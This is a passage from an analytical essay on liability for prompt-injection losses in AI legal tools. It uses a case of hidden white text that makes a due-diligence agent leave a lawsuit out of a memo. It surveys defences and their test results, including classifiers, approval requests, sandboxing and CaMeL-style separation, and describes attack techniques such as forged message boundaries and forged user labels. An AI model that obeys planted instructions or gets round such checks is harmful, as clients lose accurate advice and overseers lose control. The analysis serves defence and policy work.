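Losses in the payment cases are easier to notice and claim for than losses from corrupted advice. A bank customer can see how much money has gone and knows which bank to call. In the first nine months of Britain's rule, firms resolved 84% of claims within five business days, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on*. The client in the data-room case learns of its loss only when the distributor's claim succeeds, and may never learn about the white text. Another client might overpay for a company because of a slanted summary and never find out.

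If d is the share of losses that someone discovers and can attribute to the liable party, screening saves that party d × $8,000 a deal. The vendor will screen only if d is above 6.25%, and the firm only if d is above 18.75%.

The vendor's threshold is lower, but losses are harder to trace to it. Suppose clients discover 60% of the omissions and can hold the firm responsible for them, but can trace only 5% of all omissions to a failure in the vendor's software. Screening would save the firm $4,800 in expected liability, so it pays the $1,500, but the vendor would save only $400 and does not pay the $500. Moving the whole loss from the firm to the vendor would then leave nobody screening, even though the vendor is the cheapest cost avoider. A court could in theory restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 20, but that would mean a $40 million award for a $2 million loss.

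Liability can even discourage firms from looking for their own mistakes. A law firm that searches old data rooms for hidden text may find errors its clients have not noticed, and then have to tell them. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests a partial answer for cases with gaps in the evidence. It accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence is truly unavailable, but argues that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. If courts held missing logs against the company responsible for them, companies would have a reason to keep good logs, and more losses could be traced.

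Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa favour fines for failing to take a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows. This approach suits hidden text because an inspector can upload a doctored file and see what the tool does, without waiting for a client to lose money. However, they describe an ideal regulator and set aside the possibility that companies will capture it.

### Defensive paperwork and abandoned tools

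A company that faces liability will look for the cheapest way to reduce what it pays, which may not reduce the harm. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* argues that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about minimising risk. For example, a vendor could require the partner to tick a box confirming that they have checked every document. This costs almost nothing and helps the vendor in court, but a busy partner will probably tick the box without reading anything more.

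Certificates can have the same weakness. In a 2001 paper, Anderson criticised a security certification scheme in which vendors paid for their own evaluations and could choose a lenient evaluator. He also feared that a certificate might make courts less willing to order a vendor to disclose how its product worked. But companies are rewarded for paperwork because courts and contracts measure care badly, and abolishing liability would remove the incentive for useful precautions too.

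The other objection is that liability will stop companies from offering useful tools. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that a higher standard of care for specialist agents could lead OpenAI and Google to avoid building them. Companies with less money might then build less reliable ones, so the higher standard could leave a law firm with a worse contract-review tool.

Some withdrawals would be desirable, as Schneier on Security argues. If a tool saves $2,000 a deal but costs $2,500 in screening and expected losses, its users and their clients are better off without it. The case against liability is stronger when a tool benefits people who don't pay for it, because its maker would bear all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Herbosch lists these outside benefits among the features of AI that may call for changes in tort law. They matter less in due diligence, where the firm and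 its client receive most of the benefit and can pay for it.

The British evidence gives limited support to the worry about cost. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that payment firms' expenses rose and that stronger controls seem to have made some payments slower or more awkward, but that most firms appeared able to absorb the cost in the short term. A&O Shearman reports no evidence that firms left the market. But a new company selling legal agents may lack the customers, revenue and years of fraud data that banks already had when the rule took effect.

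For the data room, the most practical arrangement may be to keep the law firm liable to its client and tie part of the vendor's fee to tests of its screening tool. The firm, or a tester working for many firms, would plant hidden text in sample documents every few months, and the firm would withhold some of the fee if the tool missed it. The vendor would then lose money for poor screening even if no client discovered a loss. The tests would have to change often, or vendors would build filters that recognise only the test files.

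## Which defences have been built, and who built them

Paying a vendor by test results helps only if the vendor can improve the results. The vendor controls some defences, while others depend on the developer, the firm or the user. Many defences can stop an agent from sending a client's files to a stranger, but few can stop it from leaving a lawsuit out of a memo.

### Training the model

Only the developer can train a closed model to ignore planted instructions. One common method takes a document containing a planted instruction, along with two possible answers, and trains the model to favour the answer that does the user's task over the one that follows the planted instruction.

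Some recent results are very good. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 injections ten times each. With permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Anthropic model and did not adapt them to the models in the test, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

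Training can also make an agent worse at its job. SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that researchers trained to resist injection. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, the user asked an email assistant only for a summary, and an email claimed that company policy already allowed the assistant to send an acknowledgement. The original Llama sent one 54.0% of the time, and SecAlign 88.2%. In another test, the models had to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the planted instructions, but Llama flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%. A law firm would want those flags, because they could reveal that someone had doctored the seller's documents.

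*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

### Classifiers and input screening

A classifier is a model that scores text or actions for signs of an attack. Developers, vendors and firms can add one. Microsoft sells access to Prompt Shields, which the company's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes as a model for detecting and blocking malicious prompts. Meta publishes a similar model, Prompt Guard. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks web pages, files and tool results, and warns the main model when something looks like an attack.

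Classifiers are much better at detecting the usual wording of attacks than at detecting lies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard on 8,400 emails, in pairs that differed by one clause. One email in each pair claimed an authority that the user had not given. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because nothing in an email shows whether such a claim is true.

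Screening for hidden text is easier and needs no language model. Software can compare the text it extracts from a file with the text visible on the page, and flag any difference. The vendor is best placed to build this because it controls the extraction, though a firm can also run its own check first. The main drawback is the time people spend reviewing false alarms.

Cleaning up the visible text is less reliable. Choi and colleagues wrote emails whose body imitated the end of one message and the start of another from a trusted sender. An email program treats the attacker's punctuation as part of the body, but a language model may treat it as a real boundary. In tests on JSON, a common data format, this trick succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, depending on the model.

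### Approval requests

Vendors can make an agent ask the user before it runs a command or sends a message. This takes little programming, but it interrupts the user and depends on the user paying attention.

Anthropic found that users approved 97% of the requests in Claude Code. To test whether people would notice a dangerous one, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the figure only to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

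Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, because agents that need fewer approvals can work longer. The testers also had less to lose, because they were not working on their own code. But the fall in refusals over a session is good evidence that frequent requests wear people down.

People seem to review better when they are asked less often and about more substantial decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. For a due diligence tool, this suggests asking the partner to approve the list of folders the memo will cover, rather than each file.

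In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, with Enterprise customers to follow later. Auto mode checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Leaving a lawsuit out of a summary is none of these, although the separate check on incoming text might detect the white text that caused the omission.

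### Restricted permissions

Restricted permissions limit the damage a deceived agent can do. The vendor usually supplies the controls, and the deploying firm chooses the settings. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes how a healthcare technology company restricted nine agents. Each agent was to run in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer. A separate program held the passwords and added them to approved requests, so the agent never saw the passwords. The network blocked connections to any destination not on the agent's approved list.

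Maiti estimates that the sandbox slows file reading by 20% to 40%, which hardly matters because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The staff time sandboxing requires may be a bigger drawback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

In the data-room case, read-only access and a ban on sending email would protect the seller's documents from theft, but injected content could still make the agent leave something out of the memo.

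### Designs that separate instructions from documents

The strictest designs assume that a model will sometimes obey planted text and limit what can happen when it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to the data room.

| Pattern | How it works | What the white text could still do |
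|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the tool could not summarise documents |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads any documents | Change the memo |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document, and the system combines restricted answers | Change the answer for its own document |
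| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads the documents | Change the memo |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, and the program then handles the documents | Change the memo |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Change the memo, because this pattern targets instructions in the request |

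Researchers from Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose the partner asks CaMeL to summarise the manufacturer's disputes.

First, a planning model reads the partner's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the seller's documents. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

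```
files = read_folder("Data room")
memo = reader("Summarise the manufacturer's disputes", files)
save_draft(memo, folder="Partner review")
```

Next, ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. It loads the files, labels them with where they came from and who may see them, and passes them to a second model, the reader, which has no tools. The reader writes the summary, and the interpreter gives it the same labels as the files. The planning model never receives the files or the summary.

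Finally, the interpreter checks the firm's policies before each use of a tool. A policy on email might allow the system to send content c to recipient r only if:

r ∈ readers(c)

This means that r must be on the list of people who may see c.

If the white text contained an instruction to email the contracts to a stranger, nothing would happen, because the program contains no email step and the reader cannot add one. Even if the partner had asked for an email, the policy would stop the system from sending confidential files to the stranger. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an attacker plants text to change a recipient's address.

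But the white text in the distribution agreement is an instruction to omit the distributor's claim. The reader receives it along with the papers for that claim, follows it, and produces a summary without the claim. The interpreter saves the summary as planned. A complete summary would have had the same sources, permitted readers and destination, so a policy based on those labels would treat both summaries the same way.

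Researchers know about this limit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that planted text in a calendar could rewrite the body of an email even when it cannot change the recipient. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes the problem as an agent accepting untrusted data as true while its steps stay the same. According to *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), the usual remedies are action policies and user confirmation. Neither would help a partner who doesn't know the claim exists.

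### A version that would keep the claim in the memo

The map-reduce pattern handles this example better. The program could send each file to the reader separately and ask for a fixed set of fields for each dispute, such as the parties, the amount and the page. Ordinary code, with no language model, would then combine the answers into a table. The white text would reach only the call that reads the distribution agreement. The papers for the distributor's claim are in another file, so the claim would still appear in the table.

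Even with this protection, the white text could hide the claim if the doctored file were its only record. If another model turned the table into prose, the fields would have to exclude free text, or an answer could pass the planted instruction to that model. The tool would also no longer be able to connect documents, such as a contract with a clause that limits a claim described in another file. A lawyer would have to make those connections, so the tool would save less time.

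### What separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Averaged over five models, it reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Two older models accounted for most of the improvement. Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of the attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 and none worked on GPT-5.5, though stronger attacks might have. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the agents' completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

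The remaining attacks exploited the handover between agents. One agent copied text from a document into its instructions to the next, which treated the text as a genuine request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and document text through separate channels, and no attack then succeeded. The extra restriction lowered performance on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points.

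Small models do worse with these designs. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open models, most of them small, and found that the programs they wrote for CaMeL failed to run in up to 68% of attempts. The paper's defence, also called CapLite, instead lets the agent send or change something only if the user's request names the recipient, amount or object. It stopped all the attacks in 13,935 trials, but the agents completed only 29.0% of their tasks under attack, about the same as with CaMeL.

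Information-flow control uses labels like CaMeL's to decide where data may go, but doesn't always need a program written in advance. How well it works depends on the policies. *A2M* (2026) tested a defence modelled on an earlier system, FIDES, with the model GLM-4.6. Depending on the type of attack, between 11.1% and 22.9% still succeeded. *SPIDES* (2026) applies the approach to agents that browse the web, and its code is on Microsoft's GitHub page. These are research systems, and a law firm can't yet expect to find them in the tools it buys.

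### Records of sources and logs

A tool can also record which document supports each statement in its answer. Many AI search and research products show links or citations, which help a reader check what the answer contains. They are less useful against retrieval poisoning, because a citation to a planted document can be accurate. They also don't reveal omissions. To do that, the tool would have to list every file with the statements that rely on it. The partner would then see that nothing in the memo came from the distributor's papers.

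The vendor has to build such a record into the agent, because the agent can lose track of sources as it works. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examined coding agents that summarise their earlier work when their context fills up. The summaries had no field for where a note came from, so a note from a downloaded file looked the same as one from the user. In some agents, an attacker could forge the label that marks a line as the user's, and the agent would later treat that line as an instruction from the user.

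Logs help after a failure. To rerun the data-room task, an investigator would need the files, the instructions, the model version, the text the tool extracted from each file, and the tool's intermediate answers. The vendor has some of these and the firm has others. Keeping logs takes storage and creates another set of confidential documents to protect.

Security advisers tend to recommend less than this. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* quotes Microsoft's warning that, without logs, attempts to "access or summarize sensitive information can go unnoticed". A log designed to detect such attempts might show who opened the distribution agreement but not what the model did with it. The Frontier Model Forum comes closer, recommending that deployers keep audit logs for investigating incidents.

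### Builders, losses and adoption

The third column assumes American law and the vendors' standard terms, under which the law firm or its insurer usually pays for bad advice.

| Defence | Main builder | Who bears most of the loss if it is missing | Adoption in products, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Deploying firm | Common among large developers, with uneven results |
| Classifiers | Developer or vendor | Deploying firm | In Claude Code; available from Microsoft and Meta |
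| Screening for hidden text | Vendor or deploying firm | Deploying firm | Uneven; present in the Brazilian courts' Galileu |
| Approval requests | Vendor, with the user doing the checking | User or deploying firm | Common in coding tools; Anthropic is replacing many of them |
| Restricted permissions | Vendor and deploying firm | Deploying firm, and people whose data leaks | Available in coding tools; some firms add their own |
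| Separation designs | Vendor | Deploying firm | Mostly research systems |
| Source records | Vendor | Signing professional and firm | Citations are common; a record of unused files is not a standard feature |
| Logs | Vendor and deploying firm | Whoever has to prove what happened | Common for actions; less suited to rerunning a task |

Deploying firms bear most of the losses, but they depend on other companies for most of the defences. Vendors and developers would have built very few of the defences in this table if they had protected only against their own losses.

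### Whether parties protect themselves first

Maiti's account fits the prediction that parties build defences against their own losses. Maiti matches each of six threats to a rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which can require a company to notify patients after a leak. The threats include exposed passwords and stolen patient data, but none is specifically about an agent giving a wrong clinical summary. The defences therefore match the legal duty closely, although a sensible company would protect its passwords even without HIPAA.

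Galileu also fits. Brazil's labour courts built it for their own work, so a hidden command in a petition threatened their decisions. They had good reason to screen the documents, even though they were unlikely to have to pay anyone for a mistake.

Anthropic's auto mode fits the prediction less well. The company's standard terms leave most losses with the customer, yet it built the check and stopped charging users on most plans for the extra computing the check requires. The obvious explanation is commercial, since customers who trust an agent to work alone will use it more. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If lost sales counted as the developer's "own losses", almost any useful feature would confirm the prediction.

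### Whether approval requests move responsibility

Approval requests let the vendor argue after a loss that the user agreed to the command. OpenAI's terms require users to supervise agents, and Amazon's 2025 fixes to its coding tools relied on user confirmation. The 13.6% result shows that approval requests may give users little protection.

But vendors also had an innocent reason to ask users for approval, which is easy to build and sounds effective. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list it among the general precautions for agents, though they warn that tired users may approve unsafe actions. Anthropic has dropped many approval requests, which is evidence against the idea that vendors keep them mainly for legal protection, because a failed automated check is harder to blame on the user.

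Responsibility may matter more inside the customer's organisation. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers who hated approval requests. Their company considered it too dangerous, from a "security and legal standpoint", to let them skip the checks altogether. One engineer started building a tool that sent sensitive actions to a person for review, but abandoned it when auto mode arrived. Legal concern kept the requests in place for a time, but the company accepted an automated substitute. This somewhat supports the prediction, but the evidence comes from a single customer in the vendor's own publicity.

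### Whether protection against theft is ahead

The evidence is much stronger for the third prediction, that protection against theft and unauthorised actions is ahead of protection for accuracy. Separation designs control the agent's actions. Auto mode's classifier is meant never to approve sending secrets to an outsider. No defence in the table gives the same kind of assurance that a summary is complete.

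Companies also reward researchers differently for the two kinds of flaw. Microsoft's severity classification for AI rates an injection as "critical" or "important" if it steals another user's data or takes privileged actions. If it only manipulates the output, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. Such issues typically earn nothing under Microsoft's AI bug bounty, and the company's bounty for 365 Copilot treats inaccurate content the same way.

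Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The programme excludes content-related issues. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers injections that make an agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, if they work at least half the time. Someone who made a legal assistant omit a lawsuit would have trouble qualifying for any of these rewards.

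A flaw that let hidden instructions manipulate summaries in Microsoft 365 Copilot received a CVE identifier. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) shows that the flaw's severity score rated the threat to confidentiality as high but the threat to integrity, meaning unauthorised changes to information, as low.

### Other explanations for the gap

Inaccuracy is harder to specify than theft. Software can check whether an address is on an approved list, but it can't check whether a memo mentions every important dispute unless somebody has already identified those disputes. A bounty programme would also struggle to distinguish an injection from an ordinary mistake. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) says that reports about content should go through the feedback buttons in its products, because these record the context and model version that staff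 need to retrain the model.

This explains much, but not all, of the gap. A vendor can easily plant white text in sample contracts and count the omissions, much as Torrielli and colleagues tested AI reviewers with doctored papers. Google could also ask researchers for the context and model version, and pay for reports that include them.

The loss of usefulness is a good explanation for the slow adoption of CaMeL and similar designs. A vendor whose tool completed a fifth fewer tasks would lose customers to one that took more risk. It is a weaker explanation for the gap between protection against theft and protection of accuracy, because the designs that reduce usefulness mostly prevent theft and unauthorised actions. Screening for white text reduces usefulness far less and would have protected the memo.

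Concern for reputation explains some investments that liability cannot. For example, Anthropic published a comparison in which its models beat OpenAI's, though it had no apparent legal duty to do so. Concern for reputation would also lead companies to protect against data theft more than against corrupted work, because a leak makes news and a missing paragraph usually goes unnoticed. Liability would have the same effect, so the gap between the two kinds of protection cannot alone show which motive matters more.

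### Evidence that could separate the explanations

OpenAI covers its business customers against copyright claims over output, but not if they switched off relevant safety features. Similarly, a vendor that promised to pay for injection losses would have a reason to insist on screening.

Buyers could also create the incentive without a change in the law. VentureBeat advises them to require tests by outsiders and by attackers who adapt to the model, but this doesn't show what buyers demand. Banks are a promising place to look for that evidence. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, quotes the vendor's chief, Mick McNeil, as saying that no vendor "can honestly promise to catch every injection". A bank that accepts this has a strong reason to ask which injections the vendor does catch.

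Court rulings have provided little help so far. Galileu's check had already flagged the two lawyers' hidden command when the Brazilian judge fined them in *Barros*. The National Justice Council issued more detailed recommendations after that case, but they are guidance to courts and don't show whether vendors changed anything.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will allow a better test of whether liability leads vendors to build defences. It holds the makers of defective software liable for injuries but not for a business's purely financial losses. Producing a complete summary is about as hard for a medical AI assistant as for a legal one. If vendors of medical tools start to screen for hidden text and test for omissions while vendors of legal tools do not, liability would be a likely reason. Medical regulation and the greater harm to a vendor's reputation when a patient is hurt could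 also explain the difference.
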